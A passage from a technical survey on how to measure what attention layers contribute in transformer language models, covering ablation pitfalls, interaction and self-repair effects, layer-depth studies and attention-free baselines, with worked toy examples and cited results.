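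Training with dropout can also make zero a meaningful value. Dropout sets random activations to zero, so the model learns to cope with missing components, and zero ablation then mainly measures the effect of losing their information. But dropout also produces a different model, which Li and Janson expect to spread each computation over more components because any of them might be missing. Training without attention from the start, as Kim and Kim did with their forecaster, gives the other layers even more opportunity to adapt.

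### Why attention's share can't come from a subtraction

Even if a replacement did no damage, the drop would not be attention's share of the performance. Take a model with one block and no normalisation. Let e be the embedding at the last position, a the attention output there, m the feed-forward layer and U the output head. The four conditions give these logits:

    neither layer:        U·e
    attention only:       U·(e + a)
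    feed-forward only:    U·(e + m(e))
    both layers:          U·(e + a + m(e + a))

Adding attention to the model without a feed-forward layer changes the logits by U·a. Adding it to the model with one changes them by

    U·a  +  U·[m(e + a) − m(e)]

The first term is attention's direct effect. The second is the change that attention causes in the feed-forward layer's output, so it is zero if either layer is removed. Subtracting the second condition of the basic comparison from the third counts this whole term as attention's effect, whereas removing the feed-forward layer from the full model would count it as the feed-forward layer's effect.

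The problem occurs even when the feed-forward layer is linear. If m multiplies its input by a matrix, the shared term is U·m(a), which disappears when either layer is missing.

Using the direct effects alone doesn't solve this, because they don't predict what happens when a component is missing. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum of one term for each component, which is exact as long as the normalisation scale stays fixed. But the feed-forward layer's term in the full model is U·m(e + a), which already includes what the layer did with attention's output. The sum therefore describes how the intact model arrived at its logits.

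Some architectures avoid the interaction within a block. In the Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward layers of a block take the same input, so the feed-forward layer doesn't receive the attention output from its own block. In a one-block model of this kind, the contributions would add up exactly. With more blocks, the interaction returns because the second block receives the attention output of the first.

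### A task that needs both layers

A small model for the negation task shows how much the possible answers can differ. Each input has two words, "very" or "not" followed by "wonderful" or "terrible". Each word's vector has two slots. The first is 1 for "very" and "wonderful" and −1 for "not" and "terrible", and the second starts at 0. The model outputs "positive" if the last word's second slot is above zero and "negative" otherwise.

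The model has one attention layer with fixed, equal weights, which adds the average of the two words' vectors to the last word's vector. The feed-forward layer takes the size of the first slot, ignoring its sign, subtracts 1.5 and writes the result in the second slot. (Two neurons are enough for this, one for positive values and one for negative values.)

| Phrase | Right answer | First slot, attention off | First slot, attention on | Feed-forward output, attention off | Feed-forward output, attention on |
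| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very wonderful | positive | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| not wonderful | negative | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| very terrible | negative | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| not terrible | positive | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With both layers on, every answer is right. If the feed-forward layer is off, the second slot stays at zero and the model always answers "negative". If only attention is off, the feed-forward layer writes −0.5 every time, and the answer is again always "negative". The accuracies are:

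| | Feed-forward off | Feed-forward on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention off | 50% | 50% |
| Attention on | 50% | 100% |

Attention adds 0 percentage points of accuracy when the feed-forward layer is off and 50 when it is on. The basic comparison adds the feed-forward layer first, so accuracy goes from 50% to 50% to 100%, and the whole gain is attributed to attention. Adding attention first gives the same three accuracies, but the whole gain is then attributed to the feed-forward layer. These accuracies are also specific to the trained output head. A new linear readout of the first slot could get three of the four phrases right with attention alone.

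Components can also duplicate each other. Suppose a model sorts texts by topic, and either the last word alone or the earlier words are usually enough:

| | Feed-forward off | Feed-forward on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention off | 50% | 90% |
| Attention on | 90% | 90% |

Removing either layer alone from the full model does not reduce performance, but removing both reduces it by 40 points. A researcher who ablated the layers only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

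The Shapley value, used in game theory to divide a joint gain, is a component's average contribution over every order in which the components could be added. In the negation example, attention adds 0 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 25. In the topic example, it adds 40 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The feed-forward layer gets the same share as attention in both examples. The shares don't depend on the order chosen, and they add up to the total gain.

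But the averaging hides how the components work together. In the negation task, the two layers get 25 points each, although neither raises accuracy alone. Two layers that each raised accuracy by 25 points independently would get the same shares. A component's share also doesn't predict the effect of ablating it. In the topic example, attention gets 20 points, but removing it from the full model doesn't lower accuracy.

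With only two components, researchers can easily report all four accuracies instead of Shapley values. A model with 12 attention layers and 12 feed-forward layers has about 16.8 million combinations, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample. The values also include any damage from unfamiliar inputs, because every measurement in the average comes from an ablated model.

### Self-repair

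Components of real models can also compensate for one another. A later layer sometimes changes what it does when an earlier one is missing, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it is in the intact model.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct and total effects at the last token. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the normalisation scale held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from other prompts (15 for each ablation).

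For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also removes input that later layers use. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 increased its own contribution to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also reduced the total effect by lowering this logit less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing.

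At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which an earlier study of IOI had suggested leads models to keep backups.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect when removing single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for Pythia 1B. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

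Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head. Even heads in the last block of Pythia 1B showed self-repair because of normalisation, although no layer comes after them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure.

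Part of the rest comes from neurons that normally offset the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward layer often offset a tenth or more of the effect of removing one head, but in Pythia 160M the neurons responsible mostly changed from one prompt to the next.

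Attention heads can play the same role. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output and other heads that lower the logits of copied names. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two of these opposing heads explained 39% of the self-repair after the removal of three name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model, so apparent repair may be the loss of that opposition. Either way, the measured drop from removing a head is smaller than the head's direct effect.

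Ablating attention layers one at a time and adding up the drops in performance can greatly underestimate the effect of attention as a whole, because the remaining attention layers can compensate for the one that is off. With all of them off, only the feed-forward layers and normalisation can still compensate.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this contrast to find backups. It measures the effect of removing each component twice, once with the main components running and once without them, and ranks the components by how much the effect grows. In the topic example, removing the feed-forward layer has no effect while attention is on but causes a 40-point drop when attention is off, which identifies the feed-forward layer as a backup.

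Self-repair reduces the measured drop in performance and damage from unfamiliar inputs increases it, so the drop from a single ablation is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what attention contributes. A small drop is weak evidence that a layer does little unless the researcher has also removed its likely backups. A large drop is stronger evidence that the model needed context if it persists when an optimised constant replaces attention's output.

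## Removing attention from early layers and from late layers

Switching attention off everywhere gives one figure for the whole model. Removing it from only some of the layers can also show at what depth the model needs to combine tokens. Researchers do this in four ways:

| Attention removed from | Question |
| --- | --- |
| One layer | Can the rest of the model manage without this layer? |
| Layer k to the top | Had the position that gives the answer collected what it needed before layer k? |
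| The input up to layer k | Can the later attention layers do the task if they start from vectors for single tokens? |
| A window of neighbouring layers, moved up the model | At which depths can the layers outside the window not make up for the loss? |

Removing attention from the input up to layer k extends the embedding-only baseline to those layers, because every vector up to that point depends on only one token. Removing attention from layer k to the top treats the vector that enters layer k as if it were an embedding. The remaining layers can still process that vector at the position that gives the answer, but that position receives no further information from other tokens.

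One design is not enough, as a hypothetical ten-layer model illustrates. On task A, layer 2 has to copy a word to its neighbour and layer 6 has to carry the result to the end of the text. On task B, either layer 3 or layer 8 can fetch the answer without the other.

| Attention removed from | Task A fails if | Task B fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | it is layer 2 or layer 6 | never |
| Layer k to the top | k is 6 or lower | k is 3 or lower |
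| The input up to layer k | k is 2 or higher | k is 8 or higher |
| Three neighbouring layers | they include layer 2 or layer 6 | never |

The model can solve task B with attention only in layers 1 to 3 or only in layers 8 to 10, so it has two separate routes to the answer. Removing single layers doesn't expose this backup, but the two cumulative designs do. On task A, removing attention from layers 1 and 2 makes the model fail, and so does removing it from layers 6 to 10. Those ranges don't overlap, so the task needs at least two steps at different depths.

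This reasoning leaves out the damage from unfamiliar inputs, which can reach the most layers when the removal is near the input.

### Removing attention or removing the whole block

Many depth studies delete whole blocks, removing the attention layer and the feed-forward layer together. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this to GPT-2 and Pythia models, also swapped neighbouring blocks, and measured next-token predictions on a million tokens of the Pile. After most of these changes, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Deleting the first block was catastrophic and left the models' probability spread over very many tokens.

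The deleted block contained a feed-forward layer as well as attention, so that result does not by itself show that early attention is essential, as is often assumed. In Pythia, this feed-forward layer receives only the current token as input, and Chang and Bergen's results suggest that it does much of the processing that depends on the current token alone. Lad and colleagues themselves describe the first block as "an extension of the embedding".

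Removing feed-forward layers usually harms performance more than removing attention layers. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, quote such a comparison for Mistral 7B, whose average accuracy over several tasks fell from 0.703 to 0.697 without eight of its attention layers and to 0.534 without eight of its feed-forward layers. For a Llama model with an accuracy of 0.682, the corresponding figures were 0.681 and 0.619. A curve from deleting whole blocks may therefore reflect the loss of feed-forward layers more than the loss of attention.

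### Cutting off the earlier tokens

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) is the most direct study of late attention. Its models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact layer depths it reports may not carry over to current ones. It tested Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, each with 32 layers, on naming the capitals of 194 countries, answering questions about paragraphs (the SQuAD benchmark) and summarising news articles. These models were very poor at arithmetic, so it used a fourth, Llemma 7B, for adding and subtracting two or three single-digit numbers. The unmodified Llemma got about 80% of the two-number problems and about 50% of the three-number problems right.

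Ben Artzy and Schwartz changed the models in four ways, without any retraining:

- **Scrambling.** At layer k they replaced the vectors of all tokens before the current one with noise. The noise was either a random vector of the same length or the original vector with its numbers shuffled.
- **Freezing.** From layer k on, the earlier tokens' vectors stopped changing. The current token could still attend to them as they stood at layer k.
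- **Swapping.** In "What is the capital of Italy?" they replaced the vector of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt.
- **Skipping.** From layer k on, they left out the attention layers and ran only the feed-forward ones.

Only skipping removes attention. The other changes alter the information available to attention from earlier tokens. If scrambling does not harm the model, this implies that the current token no longer needs the content of the earlier ones. Harmless freezing implies only that the earlier tokens need no further processing.

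| Task | Freezing did little harm from | Scrambling did little harm from | Skipping attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | About halfway up | The top 30% | Similar to scrambling |
| Arithmetic | Layer 16 | The top 10% | Chance at every depth |
| SQuAD | Layer 20 in Llama-2, 25 in Yi, 30 in Mistral | Layers 25–27 in Llama-2, never fully in the others | Similar to scrambling |
| Summaries | The top 30% in Llama-2, the top layers in Yi; Mistral stayed slightly lower | The top layers in Yi, never in the others | Similar to scrambling |

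On the capitals task, scores often jumped from near chance to near normal within a few layers. The jump came anywhere from layer 8 (freezing in Llama-2) to layer 25 (shuffling in Yi), depending on the model and the type of change. Swapping had an equally sharp boundary. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made below the boundary, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third of the layers.

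The swap is the cleanest of these tests because the model itself produces the inserted vector when it processes text about a country. The result is hard to explain unless the last position had already collected the needed information about Italy. Ben Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. The SQuAD results for Mistral fit this two-phase account less well, because freezing still lowered performance until layer 30 of 32, so the earlier tokens needed processing through almost all the layers.

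Arithmetic is the more interesting exception. Skipping attention in the top 10% of Llemma's layers reduced accuracy to chance, but turning every earlier token into noise in the same layers did almost no harm. Missing information about the other numbers therefore can't explain the drop, although Ben Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention through to the last layer because a sum depends on every token. The last layers may instead depend on a fixed offset in the attention output, or on something that the current token contributes by attending to itself. Replacing the output with its mean would test for the offset.

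### Later layers and future predictions

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reached a similar division with a newer and larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one whole block at a time and measured how much this changed what each later block added to the residual stream. With c for a later block's contribution in the intact model and c′ for its contribution after the skip, the measure is

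    relative change  =  ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

To isolate the effect on future tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped a block only up to a chosen position in the text and measured only the positions after it. Skipping blocks in the first half changed the later calculations a great deal. Skipping blocks in the second half barely affected them, except for a few blocks at the very top. But for the prediction at the current position, the late blocks were about as important as the early ones. They conclude that the late blocks refine the current prediction and don't compute results that later tokens can reuse.

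The skipping results agree with the freezing results, although skipping one block is a gentler test than freezing all the upper ones. The main figures come from only ten school maths problems. Csordás and colleagues skipped whole blocks, so they can't tell whether the late attention layers or the late feed-forward layers refine the prediction. They did find that the size of attention's output relative to the residual stream falls sharply around the middle of the model.

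The two studies seem to disagree on arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at a time with an average vector and recorded how much the answer changed. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a simple sum, these replacements affected the answer until about the middle of the model and had very little effect after that. In Llemma, scrambling did harm until the top 10% of layers.

The interventions differ as well as the models. Erasing a digit leaves intact any copy the model has already made at another position, so this test can put the digit's last use too early. Scrambling destroys every copy outside the current position, but it also gives the attention layers vectors unlike any in training, which can put the last use too late. Replacing the vectors of all earlier tokens with average vectors at the same time would avoid the first problem and reduce the second.

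### What early attention does

Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages to explain why the first block matters so much more than the middle ones:

1. The early layers assemble tokens into words and names, which they call detokenization.
2. Layers up to about the middle build features from the context.
3. Later layers turn these features into predictions of the next token.
4. The last layers sharpen the predictions, partly by suppressing unlikely tokens.

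They present this as a hypothesis and say the boundaries are fuzzy. Part of their evidence for the first stage is that early heads give more of their attention to the five preceding tokens than later heads do. One early head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the first pieces of a four-token word to its last piece.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found support for it in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on prompts. In the first attention layer, each head scores a pair of positions using nothing but layer 0 vectors. Let e be the token embedding, p the position vector, σ the number by which normalisation divides their sum, and W and b the head's combined query and key weights. The score that decides how strongly position i attends to position j is

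    score(i, j)  =  (e_i + p_i)·W·(e_j + p_j) / (σ_i·σ_j)  +  b·(e_j + p_j) / σ_j

Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e_i·W·e_j, depends on the identity of the two tokens and is affected by their positions only through the normalisation, so it can be computed for every pair in the vocabulary. For the word piece "iens", the two tokens with the highest scores in one head were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head gave high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

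Kamoda and colleagues compared heads by measuring how well this term picks out the tokens that often come just before a given token in web text, where 0.5 is chance. The head above scored 0.88. Another scored 0.40 and gave its highest values to pairs of identical tokens. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens in both heads, but on real text, tokens in the second head attended mostly to their own positions. Removing GPT-2's first attention layer would therefore disrupt how the model combines tokens into words and remove some processing of single tokens.

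A head's weights show which tokens it prefers, but not how much of the context ends up in the residual stream. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured this on text from the Pile. They cut each passage down to its last few tokens and, at every layer, compared the final token's residual stream vector with the one from the full passage. With five tokens left, the two vectors were much more similar in the early layers than in the later ones. They still differed in the early layers, so those layers also take in some distant context.

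The same researchers checked that the similarity didn't come only from the current token dominating the early vectors. When they kept only that token and the marker that opens the text, similarity was much lower, even after the first block. Word pieces depended almost entirely on the last ten tokens, while from the first block on, punctuation and common words such as "of" drew on more distant text. A full stop doesn't need to be combined with other tokens to form a word, so the model can perhaps start on longer-range processing at once.

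Shortening the text has an advantage over every kind of ablation in this section because all the layers run normally on ordinary text. It can show what information early layers take in, but not whether the final answer depends on that information.

### Images that skip the early layers

If early layers mainly assemble word pieces into words, inputs that don't come in word pieces should not need those layers. Vision-language models provide a way to test this. A separate encoder turns the picture into vectors, called "image tokens", which then pass through the language model alongside the text.

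Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, made the image tokens skip an increasing number of blocks, starting from the input. They scored three models on six tasks, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for one that never receives the image. Skipping the first six blocks left every model above 0.9, and scores fell to the no-image level only when about half the blocks were skipped. When they instead skipped five blocks at a time and moved that window up the model, scores fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA 7B, 12 in InternVL2 8B and 16 in OneVision 4B. By contrast, when text tokens skipped just a few early blocks, performance on language tasks fell close to chance.

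The finding that image tokens can skip the early blocks is consistent with the idea that these blocks do work specific to text. It is not evidence that a model could do without early processing of its inputs, because an encoder has already processed the image tokens.

Palacios and colleagues also separated attention from the rest of the block. Layer skipping copies the image vectors past a range of blocks unchanged and stops the text from attending to them there. Their other intervention, attention knockout, only stops the text from attending to the image. It sets the attention scores from text to image tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens no weight and distributes it among the remaining ones. In OneVision, extending the knockout through layers 6 to 12 did not reduce performance, but making the image tokens skip those layers reduced it greatly. The model was evidently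 still processing the image in those layers without passing the result to the text.

High attention weights are a poor guide to where an input matters. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* that several models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B, put a lot of weight on image tokens in their first layers when answering questions about pictures. Palacios and colleagues tested the same LLaVA model, and it kept over 90% of its performance when image tokens skipped the first six blocks and the text could not attend to them there. The studies used different questions, but the contrast is large.

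### Maths and factual recall

The depth at which a model needs attention also depends on the task. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed the weights of one whole block at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On maths problems, removing block 15 or 18 of Llama or block 23 of Qwen cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no block outside the earliest and last ones stood out, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%. Fine-tuned versions of both models, including ones trained by reinforcement learning, had the same critical blocks for maths.

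Attention mattered in only some of these critical blocks. Nepal and colleagues removed the attention and feed-forward layers separately and found that both contributed at Llama's block 15 and Qwen's block 23. At Llama's block 18, removing attention had little effect, while removing the feed-forward layer did about as much damage as removing the whole block. Near the input, at block 1 in Qwen and block 2 in Llama, removing the feed-forward layer made the models fail completely, while removing attention had smaller effects.

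Part of the difference between maths and trivia may come from the length of the answers. Suppose that removing a block lowers the chance of getting any one step right to 90%. Accuracy falls by 10 points on a one-step question, but to 0.9^10, or about 35%, on a ten-step problem. An example from Nepal and colleagues fits this explanation. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages a minute, Qwen without block 23 set up the calculation correctly and in fluent English, but worked out 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Scoring each step separately would show whether the block matters more for a step of arithmetic than for recalling a fact.

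### Removing attention alone in newer models

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers, and nothing else, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including two from the Qwen-3 family. They started with the layers whose output was most similar to their input, which were mostly late ones. The table gives some of the results for Llama-2 7B, which has 32 attention layers.

| Task | Guessing | Intact | Without 8 attention layers |
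| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School science questions, easy | 25% | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| School science questions, hard | 25% | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 50% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 50% | 62.3% | 71.7% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50% | 49.4% | 49.1% |

The small losses on the science and yes/no questions suggest that the model needs few of these late layers for such tasks. The unchanged score on SST-2 is uninformative because the intact model was already guessing. Removing attention improved the score on the other set of film reviews, so the model could do better with its context than it did when intact. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) similarly found that intervening on a single attention layer can improve a vision-language model on some tasks. The same intervention on early or final feed-forward layers made performance collapse on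 all of them.

Tropeano and colleagues also found that two other measures often got worse while accuracy stayed about the same. One was calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The other was whether the words that standard explanation methods pick out as important drive the answer.

Choosing layers by how little they change the vector assumes that a small change has a small effect. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, work out when this holds. Scale the vectors before and after a layer to length 1, and let the average cosine distance between them be below ε/2. The best possible predictions of a label from the two vectors then differ by

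    average squared difference  <  2(α² + β²)·ε

where α and β limit how steeply the best prediction can change when either vector moves. Take a label coded as 0 or 1 and an ε of 0.02. With α and β both at 1, the bound is 0.08, so the layer can matter very little. With both at 5, it is 2, which is more than the largest possible difference and so guarantees nothing. A layer that adds a small mark for "not" to the vector of "wonderful" is a case of this kind, since a slight change in the vector reverses the label.

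Other recent work shows that the depth of the sensitive layers varies between models. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) makes every position in one layer attend to a single, randomly sampled token instead of removing attention.

In tests of maths and general knowledge, that paper found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was extremely sensitive to this sampling only in its first layer, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was extremely sensitive in its middle layers. The test measures only indirectly how much each layer matters, because sampling harms a head that normally spreads its attention over many tokens more than one that already focuses on a single token.

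Some newer models also mix two kinds of attention layer. Qwen3.5 0.8B has 6 layers of ordinary attention and 18 of linear attention, which takes less compute and keeps a running summary of the text. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed each kind in turn. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 21.4% without ordinary attention and to 25.0% without linear attention. Removing either kind reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 35% to zero. An embedding-only baseline for such a model has to remove both kinds.

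### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers often read a large drop from early removal and a small one from late removal as evidence that the model gathers context early and then stops needing attention. Both results have other explanations, which further measurements can separate:

| Result | Possible explanation | Extra measurement | Expected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large early drop | The layer brings in context that the task needs | Replace its output with an optimised constant | Most of the drop remains |
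| Large early drop | Later layers depend on a fixed part of its output | Replace its output with an optimised constant | Most of the drop disappears |
| Large early drop | The feed-forward layers need its output to do their own work | Restore their outputs from the intact run | The drop shrinks |
| Small late drop | The last position already has what it needs | Swap in an earlier token's vector from another prompt | The answer stays the same |
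| Small late drop | Other attention layers compensate | Remove attention from that layer to the top | The drop grows |
| Small late drop | The task is too easy, or the model was guessing anyway | Use harder items that the intact model gets right | A drop appears |

When Lad and colleagues swapped the first two blocks, performance also collapsed, even though every attention and feed-forward layer still ran. Much of the drop from removing early attention can therefore come from later layers not receiving their usual input.

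A fixed part of the output can matter just as much. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a language model's weights into subcomponents and traces which ones contribute to a prediction, such as the token ">". In layer 3, removing all but one of the traced subcomponents of the attention output lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, while removing the remaining one destroyed the prediction. That subcomponent acts like a constant and probably sets the usual size of the activations, so zeroing the whole layer would have made its attention look far more important to this prediction than it was. In layer 2, the probability fell below 0.001 in an adversarial version of the test even with a similar subcomponent left in place, so the rest of that layer's attention output was clearly necessary.

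*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) restores feed-forward outputs as a control in a study of what Gemma 3 27B does when a supplied text or image contradicts what it has learned. The experiment stops the tokens that name an entity from attending to the supplied material, from the first layer up to layer k. It then repeats this while giving those tokens the feed-forward outputs from an intact run. If the effect of blocking attention mostly disappears, the feed-forward layers must have carried much of it. But the restored outputs come from a run with attention, so they bring back information from the context. A recovery therefore shows which path the effect took, but isn't evidence that the model could have done without attention.

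If removing attention from a late layer causes only a small drop in performance, later layers may be compensating. Removing attention from that layer and every layer above it is a good test for this, but it can also cause new damage. If the larger removal hurts performance, swapping in a token's vectors from another prompt can help distinguish compensation from new damage. If the swap doesn't change the output, the model no longer uses that token's content, so the loss from the larger removal must come from something else, such as other tokens or a missing offset. The swap has to cover every position that might hold a copy of the information. Otherwise, swapping in "France" may not change the output because the model still gets "Italy" from the vector at the question mark.

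## Training models with no attention or with fixed attention

Training a model with attention removed or weakened from the start can show whether a task requires learned attention, but not whether a standard transformer relies on attention to do it. Kim and Kim's forecaster, for example, relied on attention even though a version trained without it was almost as accurate.

When a model is trained with no attention or with fixed attention, success at a task is stronger evidence than failure, because it proves that some setting of the remaining weights can do the task. A failure may mean that no such setting exists, or only that training didn't find one, perhaps because of a poor learning rate or initialization. Sometimes the architecture makes success impossible. For example, a transformer decoder without attention can't answer a question about an earlier token, because it has no other way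 to move information between positions.

### A ladder of comparison models

Attention combines information from different tokens, and it weights those tokens differently for each text. Comparing models that add these abilities one at a time can show which of them a task needs.

| Model | How tokens combine | What a gain over the row above suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged embeddings with a classifier | In one average | |
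| Feed-forward layers on each token, then an average and a classifier | In one average of processed vectors | Processing single tokens helps |
| Fixed or random mixing between feed-forward layers | In weighted sums that depend on position but not on the text | Word order or combinations of words help |
| Attention with frozen query and key weights | With weights that depend on the text through a random comparison | Choosing tokens anew for each text helps |
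| Standard attention | With weights that depend on the text through a learned comparison | Learning how to compare tokens helps |

Deep Averaging Networks, among the simplest of these models, average the word embeddings of a text and pass the result through a few feed-forward layers. They ignore word order, but *SwiftEmbed* (2025) describes their performance on text classification as surprisingly competitive.

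The comparison is fair only if the models are about equally large and equally well tuned. Removing attention also removes its parameters, so the restricted model should get larger feed-forward layers to make up for the loss.

### Concatenation in place of attention

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 165. The input has three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 27,225 possible pairs, and it learned the whole multiplication table.

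A last-token baseline would receive only the equals sign. Its best strategy would be to always answer 0, the most common result, which is correct for 945 pairs, or 3.5%. Measured against this baseline, attention accounts for nearly all of the model's success.

But Chen and colleagues also trained a network with no attention layer, which joins the embeddings of the two numbers end to end and passes them through a feed-forward layer. They report that it performed equally well and generalised faster, though they give no figures. Their explanation is that the joined embeddings let the network do without attention, and the algebra supports this. Let W_1 and W_2 be the halves of the feed-forward layer's first matrix that multiply the embeddings of a and b, and let α be the attention weights at the equals sign:

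    concatenation:   W_in · [e_a ; e_b]  =  W_1·e_a + W_2·e_b
    attention:       x_=  ←  x_= + Σ_h ( α_a^h · W_OV^h · e_a  +  α_b^h · W_OV^h · e_b )

Both lines add transformed copies of the two embeddings, so the hidden units of the feed-forward layer receive a mixture of a and b either way. Joining the vectors is enough to produce this mixture. The result shows that this task doesn't need attention, but the two numbers still have to interact somewhere. Multiplication doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so a large enough nonlinear network could in principle also compute the product from the average of the embeddings. The average would not be enough for subtraction, which does depend on order.

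The experiment also shows why retraining can't replace ablation. In the transformer, one head's attention weights changed in blocks that matched the greatest common divisors the numbers share with 165. Chen and colleagues interpret this as routing, in which the head sends each product to the right part of the calculation. The network on concatenated embeddings solved the task without an attention head, so the task doesn't require this routing, but the transformer may still use it. Ablating the head would test whether it does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence so far is only correlational.

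### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

Researchers compared models with and without attention before transformers became standard. Many text classifiers of the time ran a recurrent network over the words, then used one attention layer to take a weighted average of its outputs. The weights were easy to read as an explanation, with the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

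Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights don't reliably explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that they could often replace a trained model's weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that changing a trained model's attention weights one text at a time doesn't show that any model would learn such weights. They also trained models that gave every word the same attention weight. On some of the datasets in the dispute, these models did about as well as the original models, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

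Their most relevant test used a classifier with no recurrent layers. It processed each word separately, then took a weighted average of the results, using attention weights from a trained recurrent model. The classifier did better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights therefore contained information about which words matter that was useful outside that model.

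This classifier processed each word separately, but it was not an embedding-only baseline, because the recurrent network had processed the whole text before setting the weights. In "not wonderful", the network could give "wonderful" a low weight, and the classifier would then benefit from the negation without combining the two words. The test also doesn't prove that the weights explain the recurrent model's predictions. A weight can be informative about a word even if the model's answer depends mostly on information the recurrent layers have already carried between positions.

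The recurrent layers also make it hard to learn much from adding attention to such a model. In *Is It Worth the Attention?*, Spliethöver, Klaff and Heuer (2019) trained recurrent networks on GloVe vectors to mark where arguments begin and end in student essays. Their main model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 without attention, 0.85 with an attention layer before the first recurrent layer, and 0.67 with one between the two recurrent layers. The recurrent layers already supplied context, so the fact that attention didn't help doesn't mean that the task needs no context.

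### Constant attention in pretrained transformers

Hassid and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how much pretrained transformers need attention weights that change with the text. They replaced each head's weights with a constant matrix, the average of that head's weights over many texts. They kept the rest of the pretrained model and trained a classifier on its outputs, so the experiment lies between an ablation and a full retraining.

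Across six tasks, performance fell by only 8% on average relative to the same setup with ordinary attention. Replacing half the attention matrices reduced performance little or not at all. The stronger models lost more than the weaker ones, which suggests they had learned to make better use of attention.

A constant matrix still moves information between tokens. If a head usually attends to the previous word, its average weights will still favor that word. The averages also came from trained attention, and constant matrices made without any reference texts did poorly. So Hassid and colleagues showed that these tasks don't require attention weights to adapt much to each text, which is a much weaker claim than saying the tasks need no attention.

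### Random mixing from the start

MixiT, a design from 2025, goes further by using no trained attention in its mixing. Each attention matrix is the identity matrix plus random numbers whose average has been subtracted. Every position therefore keeps its own vector and adds a random blend of the others. The matrices are the same for every text and never change, while the embeddings and feed-forward layers train as usual.

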